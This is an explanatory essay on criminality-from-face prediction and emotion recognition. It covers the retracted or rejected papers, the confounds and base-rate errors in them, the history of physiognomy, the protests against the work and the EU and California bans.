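# AI research abandoned under moral stigma: criminality prediction, emotion recognition and similar work

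## Which AI research lines were shunned on moral grounds, and what counts as abandoning one?

Since about 2016, scientists, campaigners and lawmakers have condemned several lines of artificial intelligence research on moral as well as scientific grounds. Most of the anger has been directed at criminality-from-face prediction, which trains software to label a photographed person as criminal or non-criminal, and emotion recognition, which infers what someone feels from the face, voice, body signals or text. Work on guessing sexual orientation, ethnicity or dishonesty from a camera image has met similar hostility. Moral stigma is disapproval that attaches to the people who do the work as well as to the work itself. In some of these cases institutions retracted papers, withdrew publicity or banned uses; in others the work carried on. The outcome matters more widely because some people hope that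 disapproval could also hold back research that gives AI systems dangerous abilities.

The main episodes, in order:

- November 2016: a paper describes software that sorts convicted men from others by their ID photographs. Its authors, Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, go on to defend it against an outcry.
- 2018: Wang and Kosinski publish a study on detecting sexual orientation from facial images, which Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, places among the more controversial classifiers.
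- 2019: *A Replication Study* (2019) repeats the sexual orientation work.
- 2019: marketing material surfaces for a Hikvision camera that supposedly tells Uyghurs from Han Chinese, as Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, report.
- 2020: Harrisburg University takes down a press release about criminality software, and the authors of a separate criminality paper agree to its retraction.
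- September 2023: the EU's Court of Justice refuses access to documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded trial of lie detection at borders, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*
- February 2025: EU bans on several AI practices take effect, among them inferring emotions at work and in education, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* records.
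- September 2026: California forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, under a law whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026).

### How a face classifier works

Most of the disputed systems are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) describes how developers build one. They collect photographs and label each one, for example as "criminal" or "non-criminal". The program turns each image into numbers and combines them, using adjustable weights, into a guess. Developers train it by running it repeatedly on the labelled examples and adjusting the weights to bring its guesses closer to the labels. They then run it on a test set of images not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the guess matches the label.

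A high accuracy figure therefore shows that the program can reproduce the labels on images from that collection, but not how it does so. Bowyer and colleagues point out that if every criminal in the collection wore a black hat and everyone else a white one, a program could score 100% from hat color alone. A difference that accompanies the trait of interest and lets the classifier succeed without detecting that trait is called a confound. It need not be visible to a person, and could be the make of camera or the file format.

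As a demonstration, Bowyer and colleagues labelled 1,721 police mugshots from one public dataset "criminal" and 1,721 ordinary photographs from another "non-criminal", then trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. The classifier used only a crude count of edge directions in each small patch of a picture. It reached 95.86% accuracy on the remaining 40%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third dataset, whose subjects they expected to have almost no convictions, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The classifier had learned to tell the first two datasets apart, which was no use for classifying photographs from a third. The papers claiming success at criminality prediction had not tested their classifiers on a separate dataset in this way.

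Even an honest accuracy figure can mislead when the trait is rare. Wu and Zhang made this point about their own classifier, which flagged 89% of the convicted men and 7% of the others. They took China's crime rate as 0.36% and applied Bayes' rule:

P(criminal | flagged) = (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.39%

In a population of 100,000 men, the tool would flag about 320 offenders and nearly 7,000 innocent men. Wu and Zhang offered this calculation to calm critics who had read 89% as the chance that a flagged man would break the law, and they said they opposed any practical use. But the calculation also supports the critics, because a police force using the tool would suspect about 22 innocent men for every offender it flagged.

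### Physiognomy and its fall

The stigma is much older than AI. Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from facial features, is the subject of a treatise from about 300 BC that was long attributed to Aristotle. The Swiss theologian Johann Caspar Lavater revived the subject with his *Physiognomische Fragmente*, published between 1775 and 1778, according to *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* (2021). In the late nineteenth century, the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso applied it to crime. He taught that a trained observer could recognize a "born criminal" by facial and bodily throwbacks to earlier stages of human evolution. Sublime groups these doctrines with phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull. Their adherents used all of them to defend slavery and imperialism, and later the eugenics of the Third Reich.

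Accounts differ on when physiognomy lost its standing. Goldenfein holds that it had lost it by 1877, when Francis Galton, the founder of British eugenics, overlaid portraits of convicts in the hope of finding a typical criminal face. The supposed marks of criminality faded in the composite, leaving what Galton called the "common humanity" of the sitters. Lombroso's theory later collapsed because he had not used valid control groups. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) dates the label "pseudoscience" to the years after the fall of Nazism, which had made physiognomy part of its ideology. These accounts could both be right if physiognomy was discredited scientifically before it lost its respectability. The evidence was poor well before 1900, yet Lombroso still found a following. The subject seems to have become disreputable only after people saw how a state could use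 it.

Inferring people's traits from their faces did not stay shunned everywhere. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* attacks an algorithm that Safra and colleagues published in 2020 to score the trustworthiness of faces, while *Your Face Mirrors Your Deepest Beliefs* describes in positive terms an "emerging field" boosted by deep learning. *Facing Identity* (2024) reports that the scholars Stark and Hutson call such systems "physiognomic AI" and want governments to ban them outright.

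Emotion recognition fits this history less well than its critics tend to assume. Sublime quotes a 1778 definition of physiognomy that expressly excludes "all temporary signs of emotions". Bowyer and colleagues called criminality prediction an illusion, but in the same paper they counted reading facial expressions among the sound kinds of face analysis. Anyone who thinks emotion recognition is pseudoscience needs a separate argument that doesn't rest on Lombroso's failure.

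### Objections that better technology answers, and one that it does not

Opponents often combine several complaints in one sentence. EPIC, a US privacy group, warned in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* of "a mass surveillance system whose efficacy is unsubstantiated by scientific evidence". The complaint about surveillance needs different evidence from the complaint about efficacy.

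One objection is invalidity, the claim that the method does not work because either the face does not carry the information or the software does not extract it. This is a factual claim, and a good enough experiment could overturn it.

Another is harm from error, the damage a tool does when it misjudges people. The labour unions behind California's law made this kind of argument in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that an emotion recognition tool trained on biased data might tag some workers' ordinary speech as "aggressive" and cause them to lose their livelihoods.

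Another objection is harm from success, the damage a tool would do even if it were always right. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy wrote to the same committee that what workers think silently and how they feel on a given day "are literally what privacy is made of". A more accurate tool makes that intrusion worse. Bowyer and colleagues object to the Hikvision camera on similar grounds. They accept that software can tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, but say it exposes innocent people to discrimination "regardless of the correctness" of its output.

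Daniel Castro argues in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?* that critics of emotion recognition contradict themselves, because if the technology cannot detect emotions it cannot invade anyone's privacy, and if it does invade privacy it must work. His objection holds against writers who claim both that the software can read minds and that it doesn't work, but not against the more careful argument that the tool will misjudge people if it fails and expose them if it succeeds. A camera trained on a worker's face all day is intrusive even if the software behind it is poor. Castro's own view is that emotion recognition "frequently works but has many limitations", and a tool like that could easily misjudge some people and expose others.

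The distinction matters once the technology improves, because the objection from invalidity then no longer holds. Harm from error shrinks too, though slowly for rare traits. If Wu and Zhang's classifier wrongly flagged 1% of innocent men instead of 7%, it would still flag three innocent men for every offender. If the tool were perfect, harm from success would be the only remaining objection. That is the only objection to research on dangerous AI capabilities, where the worry is that the research will work. So a case in which people dropped a technology because it was useless is weak evidence about whether they would drop a useful one.

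Official reasoning sometimes mixes scientific and moral objections. The European Commission's *Recital 44* justifies the EU's ban on emotion recognition by citing first limited reliability and poor generalisation across cultures, then discrimination, and finally the imbalance of power at work and in education. Yet the ban exempts medical and safety uses. A tool that is too unreliable for a manager to use would be no more reliable in a clinic, so the exemption makes sense mainly if the ban is largely based on concerns about power and intrusion.

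### What would count as abandonment

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as a decision by those with authority over a system to stop developing, deploying or using it because of its actual or potential harms. It contrasts this with repair, which keeps the system and fixes its faults. This definition suits individual products, but for a whole line of research it helps to look at four activities, any of which can stop while the others continue.

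| Activity | What stops | Evidence that it has stopped | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Researchers submit no new papers, or journals and conferences refuse them | Counts of new papers, under every name the subject goes by, falling over several years | The retraction of one paper |
| Funding | Agencies, companies and investors stop paying | Award records; published rules that exclude the subject | The end of one project |
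| Selling | Vendors withdraw the product | End-of-sale notices, closed access for existing customers, no rival filling the gap | One firm's announcement |
| Using | Police forces, employers or schools switch the system off | Terminated contracts, procurement records, inspections | A ban with no record of enforcement |

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. It is the most visible of these signs but among the least informative about a field, because journals can retract only what they have published. Wu and Zhang posted their paper to a public repository, so no journal could retract it.

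Funding is harder to trace because the records often belong to private parties. In the iBorderCtrl case, the court withheld documents to protect commercial interests, even though rights groups and lawmakers had heavily scrutinized the project. Sales are easier to check, and they suggest that emotion recognition has not been generally abandoned. In April 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found companies "currently marketing and deploying" tools that claim to determine a person's emotional state. As for use, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that a year after the EU prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, which could mean either that everyone complied or that no authority investigated.

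Whether a system counts as abandoned can also depend on the place. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and counted 24 systems as abandoned, but some systems had been dropped in one place and kept in another. For example, dozens of US police departments used the crime-forecasting product PredPol, and only some of them gave it up. The count of 24 out of 40 doesn't measure how often protest succeeds, because the researchers chose cases partly for how well the public record documented them. They also suspect that shareholder pressure or poor financial prospects lay behind some decisions that organisations explained in other terms.

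### Stigma, refutation and law

Scientific refutation shows that a claim is false or that the evidence for it is worthless, and it need not carry any blame. Bowyer and colleagues describe a case from kinship detection, which tries to tell from two photographs whether the people in them are related. In a widely used dataset, each pair of relatives came from a single original picture, so a program could succeed by comparing colours instead of faces. The researchers who noticed this urged colleagues to stop using the data. The flaw resembled the one in the criminality studies, but the researchers proposed using better data and did not suggest that the question itself was shameful.

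Wu and Zhang had a different experience. They conceded some technical points, calling it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as ground truth, but they resented the charge of scientific racism and came to regret using the word "physiognomy" at all. Researchers can answer a refutation with a better experiment, but it is much less clear how they could overcome a stigma, since a more accurate criminality detector would have alarmed many of the same critics more.

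Legal prohibition differs from both because it binds people who share neither the doubts nor the disapproval. The EU prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, according to *Prohibited practices* from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. These are the selling and using rows of the table; the prohibitions do not mention publishing or funding. The ban on predicting crime is also limited to systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. California's law is narrower still, because it restricts employers but leaves vendors free to sell. It sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation and exempts some aviation, defence and national security work.

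Refutation, stigma and legal bans can each lead to another, in more than one order. Physiognomy was refuted early, and the stigma against it hardened later. The 2016 criminality paper drew an outcry almost at once, and much of the detailed technical criticism followed, which suggests that moral alarm can attract the people who then find the errors. Stigma may also keep evidence from accumulating. In their original paper, Wu and Zhang gave "stigmas associated with social Darwinism" as one reason why so few researchers had tested whether faces reveal character. Lawmakers can also act without a settled refutation. The California committee called emotion inference "scientifically questionable" but treated the accuracy of the tools as "an open question", and the legislature still banned employers from using them.

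## Why was research on predicting criminality from faces rejected and retracted?

Most of the argument over predicting criminality from faces concerns three papers. Wu and Zhang's 2016 paper drew fierce criticism but no formal sanction. Hashemi and Hall reported 97% accuracy in *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* in early 2020, but retracted the article within the year because they had not sought ethics approval. A paper from Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania was announced in a press release but rejected for publication. No publisher said publicly that any of these results were wrong, although other scientists had good reasons to think they were.

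### Identity photographs of Chinese men

Wu and Zhang gathered 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or visible scars. They classed 730 of the men as criminals. Of those 730 photographs, 330 came from police wanted notices and the rest came from a city police department under a confidentiality agreement. The 1,126 "non-criminal" photographs came from the web and showed waiters, taxi drivers, lawyers, professors and others. The labels were imprecise. Wu and Zhang described the criminals as convicted, but a man on a wanted notice may be only a suspect, and their breakdown of the 730 into 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders adds up to 771.

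Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, evened out the brightness and trained four kinds of classifier. The best was a convolutional neural network, which learns which small visual patterns help to separate the categories. To test it, they split the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part. The network labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly, compared with 61% for always answering "non-criminal". They took this as evidence for "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

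They expected scepticism and ran further checks. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy dropped to 48%, and they concluded that the network had not simply memorised the sample. When they added visual noise to mask any trace of particular cameras, accuracy fell but was still 76.88%. Both checks were sensible, but neither could detect a difference in how the two groups of men had posed.

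Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington thought they could see such a difference. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for their course Calling Bullshit, looked at the three facial measurements that Wu and Zhang had found most predictive. On average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4% more curved, the angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6% closer together. A smile straightens the upper lip and widens the angle at the nose, so the men from the web may have been smiling faintly, as people do in pictures for company websites, while nobody had chosen the police photographs to flatter. That would explain the lip and the angle, but not the eyes. Bergstrom and West had only six sample photographs and some composite faces to work from, so their explanation is a good hypothesis but remains unproven.

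They also pointed out that the classifier might have learned to predict who gets convicted rather than who commits crimes. Research suggests that juries convict unattractive defendants more often, and Chinese judges may share this bias.

Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed", and admitted that they had not controlled for these faint expressions. This hardly helps their case, because a program that separates relaxed faces from strained ones is no better at finding criminals than one that detects smiles. They confirmed that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the non-criminal photographs for their websites. They also apologised for having no data on social class, and guessed that accuracy would drop if they controlled for it. Together, these concessions undermine most of the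 original claim.

Wu and Zhang's main defence was that readers had mistaken their aim, and that they only wanted to know whether a machine could acquire human-like first impressions of faces. Goldenfein notes that other researchers in this area have also avoided the politics of physiognomy by presenting their work as a study of stereotypes. Wu and Zhang's defence doesn't fit their experiment, because teaching a program people's impressions would have required those impressions as labels, and they used police records. The only human judgments in the paper came from 50 students, who said whether each of seven computer-made composite faces looked criminal.

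### The charge of scientific racism

The month Wu and Zhang's paper appeared, the AI researcher Kate Crawford called it "literal phrenology" and "dangerous pseudoscience" in The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016). She also accused Wu and Zhang of knowing that the work was ethically and scientifically problematic and doing it anyway out of curiosity.

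The best-known attack was *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, published in 2017 by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, who worked at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist. It set Wu and Zhang's paper in the history of scientific racism and argued that machine learning was making old prejudices look objective. According to Identity Week's *Google calls Chinese criminal face recognition research deeply problematic*, the three found the work troubling "both ethically and scientifically". Wu and Zhang had built their case partly on Todorov's research into first impressions, which predicts what viewers will think of a face. Viewers often agree with one another, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that they can all be wrong.

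Wu told a reporter that the charge of scientific racism was "groundless" and that the critics had resorted to name calling, according to Hollingsworth's *Chinese professor rejects racism charge over facial analysis research that 'identifies criminals'*. IPS News' *Algorithms associating appearance with criminality have a dark past* gives a fair explanation of why the two sides misunderstood each other. When Wu and Zhang conceded that a conviction does not prove guilt, they seem to have meant that their sample was statistically skewed, whereas their critics thought it was wrong in itself to treat convicted people as a natural kind of person.

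None of this led to a formal outcome. Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) reported that the study was no longer in the repository where Wu and Zhang had posted it. But their reply to critics circulates with the complete original paper attached, so people can still read and build on the work. Hashemi and Hall did so three years later, citing it as a demonstration of the link between faces and crime.

### American mugshots and a 97% result

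Hashemi and Hall wrote that Lombroso's research had "triggered" their study. They labelled 5,000 mugshots from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) database as criminal, and 5,000 pictures from five collections of face photographs as non-criminal. They converted the colour pictures to greyscale, removed smiling or frowning faces from the non-criminal set, cropped every picture to the face and resized it to 128 by 128 pixels. Their network reached 97% accuracy, which they said "exceeds our expectations".

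The two sets now looked alike to a human eye. Bowyer and colleagues found four differences that cropping and resizing had not removed, each of which matched the labels perfectly:

- Every criminal picture came from the NIST database, and every non-criminal picture came from somewhere else.
- The mugshots were paper prints that technicians had photographed with one model of Kodak camera. The other pictures showed live people in front of various cameras.
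- The mugshots were PNG files, a format that keeps every detail, while the others were JPEGs, which discard some.
- The mugshots had always been grey. Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

Any of these could be enough. Camera sensors leave faint noise patterns in their images, which forensic analysts use to identify the camera that took a photograph. A neural network could do the same, in which case the program was detecting Kodak cameras rather than criminality.

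Bowyer and colleagues had trained their crude classifier, which scored 95.86%, on mugshots from the same NIST database. Its score shows that a program can come within about a percentage point of Hashemi and Hall's result without detecting criminality. Hashemi and Hall's network may have worked differently, but they never ran the outside test that might have shown that it did.

Bowyer and colleagues also noticed that Hashemi and Hall said they had obtained 8,401 mugshots, while NIST's own page lists 3,248 images of 1,573 people. Nobody has explained the gap. If the 5,000 images in the study came from so few people, many of them probably appeared in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the network's score further.

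Hashemi and Hall also concluded that their classifier showed "little to no gender bias", but their own figures show that this was wrong. The network missed 142 criminal pictures, 19% of which showed women. It therefore missed about 27 of the 204 women in the criminal set, or 13%, but only about 2% of the men. Among the non-criminals, it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the men and 1.8% of the women. The network had apparently learned that a female face was probably non-criminal, which was true in this collection. Its accuracy stayed near 96% when Hashemi and Hall retrained it on men alone, so sex was not its main clue.

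The article passed peer review with their admission that the two sets of pictures came from different sources. They thought this difference "might have slightly contributed" to the result, and they wrote that it would be "too ambitious" to expect the same accuracy elsewhere.

Hashemi and Hall (2020) state in *Retraction Note* that they withdrew the article because they "did not seek approval from their ethics committee" before a study using human biometric data. Both agreed to the retraction. The notice does not mention any error in the data, method or conclusion, and the same reason could apply to a sound study of ageing that had skipped ethics approval. It also doesn't explain what led them or the journal to look into the matter. A reader who learns only that the article was retracted could easily assume that it had been officially refuted.

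### The Harrisburg press release

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University announced software that it said could identify criminals from a photograph of the face alone, with "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias." The researchers were professors Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian and doctoral student Jonathan Korn, a former New York police officer. Their paper was titled *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*.

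Outsiders could not assess Harrisburg University's software. Techdirt's *Harrisburg University Researchers Claim Their 'Unbiased' Facial Recognition Software Can Identify Potential* (2020) complained that the announcement did not link to any research documents. The announcement also did not explain whose photographs the team had used or how it had measured racial bias. Input's *Researchers still foolishly think AI can predict criminality by looking at photos* reported Sadeghian's claim that the software could extract "minute features in an image that are highly predictive of criminality".

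Wu and Zhang had opposed any practical use of their classifier, but the Harrisburg team advertised uses for theirs. Korn promised law enforcement agencies "a significant advantage", and Ashby, quoted by ZME Science, also spoke of military applications. This probably explains some of the alarm, since the team was openly proposing police use.

People on Twitter ridiculed the announcement, and the university deleted it. Vice's *University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm* reported that Ashby said it would stay down until the team could draft a version that addressed the concerns. But VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures* found in June that the new release was identical to the old one.

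The university said that the paper would appear in a Springer Nature book series, but Springer Nature said that "at no time was this accepted for publication". By the publisher's account, the team submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish, the series editor decided on 16 June to reject the "final paper", and the authors heard on 22 June. Both sides may have believed what they said, since an earlier version than the "final" one could have got further, and the researchers may have mistaken encouragement for acceptance. The university took down its announcement and, as BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* reports, said that its staff's research did not necessarily reflect its own views.

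An open letter against the paper is also dated 22 June. If Springer's chronology is right, the letter came six days after the rejection and could not have caused it, though the uproar in May could still have influenced the editor. Springer keeps the reasons in the reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers objected to the method, the subject or both.

### Can anyone label a face "criminal"?

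Photographing everyone in the same way would, in principle, solve the camera problem. Bowyer and colleagues raised a difficulty that better photographs would not fix. They imagine five pictures of one man. In picture A, he has never thought of breaking the law. In B, he has decided to commit a crime, and in C, he has committed it and got away with it. Picture D shows him in prison, and E shows him after his release. The developer of a criminality detector has to label each picture.

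Labeling a person's face "criminal" both before and after a crime makes sense only if some people are born criminals and their faces show it, which was Lombroso's theory. If the label instead changes when the person forms the intention, commits the act or is convicted, that event must alter the face. It is also unclear whether release would change the face back. Bowyer and colleagues know of nobody who argues that such events change a face, and they conclude that the task has no coherent definition.

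Legal definitions of crime also vary by place and time. Some US states allow recreational use of marijuana while federal law forbids it, so the same face would need different labels under state and federal law. US states made marital rape a crime only between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s. Even under one set of laws, mugshots are a poor guide to who is guilty, because police take them on arrest, before any court has ruled.

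The puzzle refutes the idea that a face carries a mark of crime, but it doesn't quite prove Bowyer and colleagues' claim that prediction is impossible, because a classifier needs only a correlation. Police arrest far more men than women, so a program that only recognised men would do better than chance at predicting who in a mixed crowd had been arrested. Poverty, ill health and hard living may also affect how a face looks. In one Cornell study that took its photographs from a single source, human viewers picked out convicted people slightly more often than chance, although its author thought that things other than the face probably explained their judgments. A program that used such correlations could make somewhat accurate predictions, but it would label people as likely criminals because of their sex or poverty.

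### The Coalition for Critical Technology's letter

The open letter of June 2020 came from the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of scholars who oppose technologies they believe reinforce racism and what they call the carceral state, meaning prisons, police and the institutions around them. About 1,700 academics and practitioners signed it. According to Biometric Update's *Scientists, sociologists speak out against biometrics research that allegedly predicts criminals*, the signers included Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, all known for research on racial bias in face recognition.

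The Coalition's central claim was that no system for predicting criminality could be free of racial bias, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". It argued that a program can learn who is a "criminal" only from records of arrests and convictions, which depend on where police patrol and how courts treat defendants. It cited "countless studies" showing that the American justice system treats people of colour more harshly at every stage. A program trained on that system's records will learn the effects of this treatment as if they were facts about faces.

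More accuracy would not help. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two districts have broken the law, and that police catch 60% of offenders in the heavily policed district but only 30% in the quiet one. The records will then mark 6% of people in the heavily policed district as criminals and 3% in the quiet one. A program that reproduced the records perfectly would score 100% for accuracy, but it would flag people in the heavily policed district twice as often, even though people in both districts offend at the same rate. It would also pass a bias test against the same records, because it would make no errors in either district. The Harrisburg team may have found "no racial bias" this way, but nobody can check without the paper.

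This is a strong argument against trusting such a tool. Some signatories went further. Sonja Solomun, a research director at McGill University, told a reporter that criminality "cannot be predicted. Full stop", because it is a social construct. That does not follow, since marriage is also a social construct, with rules that differ from country to country, and a person's age is still a fair guide to whether they are married. It does follow that a successful prediction would reveal as much about police and courts as about the person in the photograph. Wu and Zhang responded to the problem of labels by suggesting that human experts could take care to make legal decisions that ignored the looks of the accused, but they did not explain how anyone would know when the experts had succeeded.

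According to Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is*, the Coalition made three demands. It wanted Springer to withdraw its offer to publish the Harrisburg paper and explain how it had evaluated the paper. It wanted Springer to condemn publicly any attempt to predict criminality from police and court data, and to admit that it had encouraged such work in the past. And it wanted all publishers to refuse similar studies in future. The letter also covered crime prediction that used police records rather than faces.

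Springer responded only about the Harrisburg paper, which it said it had never offered to publish. The complaint about its past publications had some basis, because a Springer Nature journal had published Hashemi and Hall's article that same year.

### What the accuracy figures would mean in use

The base-rate calculation that gave a man flagged by Wu and Zhang's classifier a 4.39% chance of being a criminal can also be applied to the other two papers. Hashemi and Hall's network correctly flagged 4,881 of 5,023 criminal pictures (97.2%) and wrongly flagged 192 of 4,977 non-criminal pictures (3.9%). The Harrisburg team reported only an accuracy of 80%, so the last row assumes that its software was right 80% of the time for both criminals and non-criminals. For comparison, all the calculations use China's crime rate of 0.36% instead of the American rate.

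| Paper | Criminals flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhang | 89% | 7% | 4.4% |
| Hashemi and Hall | 97.2% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Harrisburg University | 80% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 1.4% |

A man flagged by Wu and Zhang's classifier would be more likely guilty than innocent only if it flagged fewer than about 0.32% of innocent men, about a twentieth of its actual rate.

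The figure of 0.36% is the weak point in this calculation. A crime rate normally counts offences over a year, but the calculation needs the share of men who are criminals, which depends on who counts as one. If 5% of men had ever been convicted, the chance for a flagged man would rise from 4.4% to 40%. The calculation therefore has the same problem as the five photographs. All these figures also favour the papers, because they are based on reported error rates that probably reflect differences in smiles and cameras.

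### How much of the rejection was scientific?

The scientific objections were enough to discredit the two papers that outsiders could read. Bowyer and colleagues proposed that journals reject any paper in which the images for each label come from a different source. This rule would have stopped both papers without any reference to crime or race. The case is stronger against Hashemi and Hall, because others could inspect and partly rebuild their data. Wu and Zhang took more precautions and the police photographs remained confidential, so the case against them relies more on inference.

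The objections to the Harrisburg paper were mostly moral, and more or less had to be, because the signatories had little information beyond a press release. They could say that earlier work of this kind had failed and that the labels were suspect, but they could not point to an error in a method that nobody had described.

Many critics objected on both scientific and ethical grounds. The Living Library's *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, for instance, refers to "scientifically and ethically dubious measures such as criminality". The two objections can be separated by considering how each critic would respond to a much better study. Bowyer and colleagues describe one, although they expect it to fail. A researcher would photograph pairs of identical twins of whom only one had a criminal record, or crop an offender and a lookalike from the same group photograph. An independent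 body would keep the test pictures hidden so that nobody could tune a program to them. Bergstrom and West objected largely to the evidence, and concluded that nobody need worry about the ethics of detecting "pre-crime just yet". A positive result from a well-run twin study would presumably make them worry about the ethics, whereas the Coalition's demand would требовать publishers to reject the study whatever it found.

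Jonathan Frankle, a computer scientist who had worked on privacy at Georgetown University, disliked the research but told Undark in 2017 that it was better for academics to do such work "in the open" than for a private company to do it and sell the result to the police. Bowyer and colleagues could find the confounds in Hashemi and Hall's data only because the article described its sources in detail, which supports Frankle's view. The Harrisburg software may have had the same flaws, but its developers never published enough for anyone to check.

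## Why did companies and lawmakers turn against emotion recognition?

Emotion recognition was already on sale when the campaign against it began, whereas criminality prediction was rarely used outside research. By 2018 Microsoft and Affectiva, a firm spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were advertising software that detected feelings from faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the psychological assumptions behind such products in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that the evidence did not support them. Some vendors then withdrew the feature, and lawmakers in the EU and California banned some uses of it. Research on emotion recognition remains lawful in both places.

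### From a face to an emotion label

Most emotion recognition systems rely on the theory of Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who visited the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions of six emotions he called basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. According to *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 paper, the theory's long dominance may have led scientists to study how people read facial expressions more than how they produce them.

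In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a notation for faces, the Facial Action Coding System. It gives a number to each movement that a trained observer can see, such as raising the inner eyebrows, and calls the movement an action unit. Barrett and colleagues list the combinations that the theory assigns to each emotion:

| Emotion | Expected movements |
|---|---|
| Anger | Brows lowered, upper eyelids raised, eyelids and lips tightened |
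| Disgust | Upper lip raised |
| Fear | Brows and upper eyelids raised, or upper eyelids raised and lips stretched |
| Happiness | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised and pulled together, lip corners pulled down, and either the folds beside the nose deepened or the chin raised |
| Surprise | Brows and upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped |

Few psychologists think facial movements match emotions perfectly. Defenders of the theory accept that a movement may be missing, and that people hide or exaggerate their feelings to suit the occasion. They still hold that each emotion has a core pattern of movements from which an observer can identify it.

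An emotion recognition program first finds the face in an image and marks points such as the corners of the mouth. Some programs then detect action units and look up the matching emotion, so raised cheeks and raised lip corners give "happy". Others go straight from image to emotion. Their developers train a neural network on photographs that people have labelled with emotions, in the same way as the criminality classifiers. Both kinds can give a score for each emotion. Microsoft's program returned scores for the six basic emotions, contempt and "neutral".

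Detecting facial movements is easier than inferring emotions from them. Barrett and colleagues report that the best programs agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 contest on everyday photographs, accuracy was below 83%, and entrants scored under 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false detections and missed movements. Programs have probably improved since then, but even perfect detection of a scowl would not show whether the person was angry.

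Training directly on emotion labels does not avoid the problem, because the labels usually come from people looking at the photographs. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined two leading datasets, AffectNet and RAF-DB, whose makers had collected pictures by searching the internet. Nobody had a record of what the people in the pictures felt, so a program that scores 89% on RAF-DB has matched the annotators' opinions 89% of the time.

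### How often do angry people scowl?

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, had long criticised Ekman's theory. One of her four co-authors, Aleix Martinez, is an engineer who builds software to detect facial movements, so the review came partly from within the field. The Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, says it drew on more than 1,000 published findings, covering adults in rich countries and in small, remote societies, as well as children and people blind from birth.

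The team asked how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion ("reliability") and how rarely they make it when they don't ("specificity"). It also asked whether the results held across cultures and situations.

The main evidence on reliability came from Duran and Fernández-Dols's statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Experimenters had typically shown people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, and recorded their faces. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In an earlier version of the summary, people made the expected face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. The theory is therefore partly right, but a system that relies on scowls to detect anger will miss most cases.

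Evidence on specificity was scarcer, because most studies did not record how often people made the face without the emotion. The answer matters a great deal for software. Suppose an office worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 22% of those moments, but also scowls in 5% of all other moments because of concentration or bright light. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(angry | scowling) = (0.22 × 0.05) / (0.22 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

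Only the 22% comes from the research, and it is an average over six emotions. With these figures, if a program detected every scowl perfectly and reported each one as anger, about four in five of those reports would be wrong.

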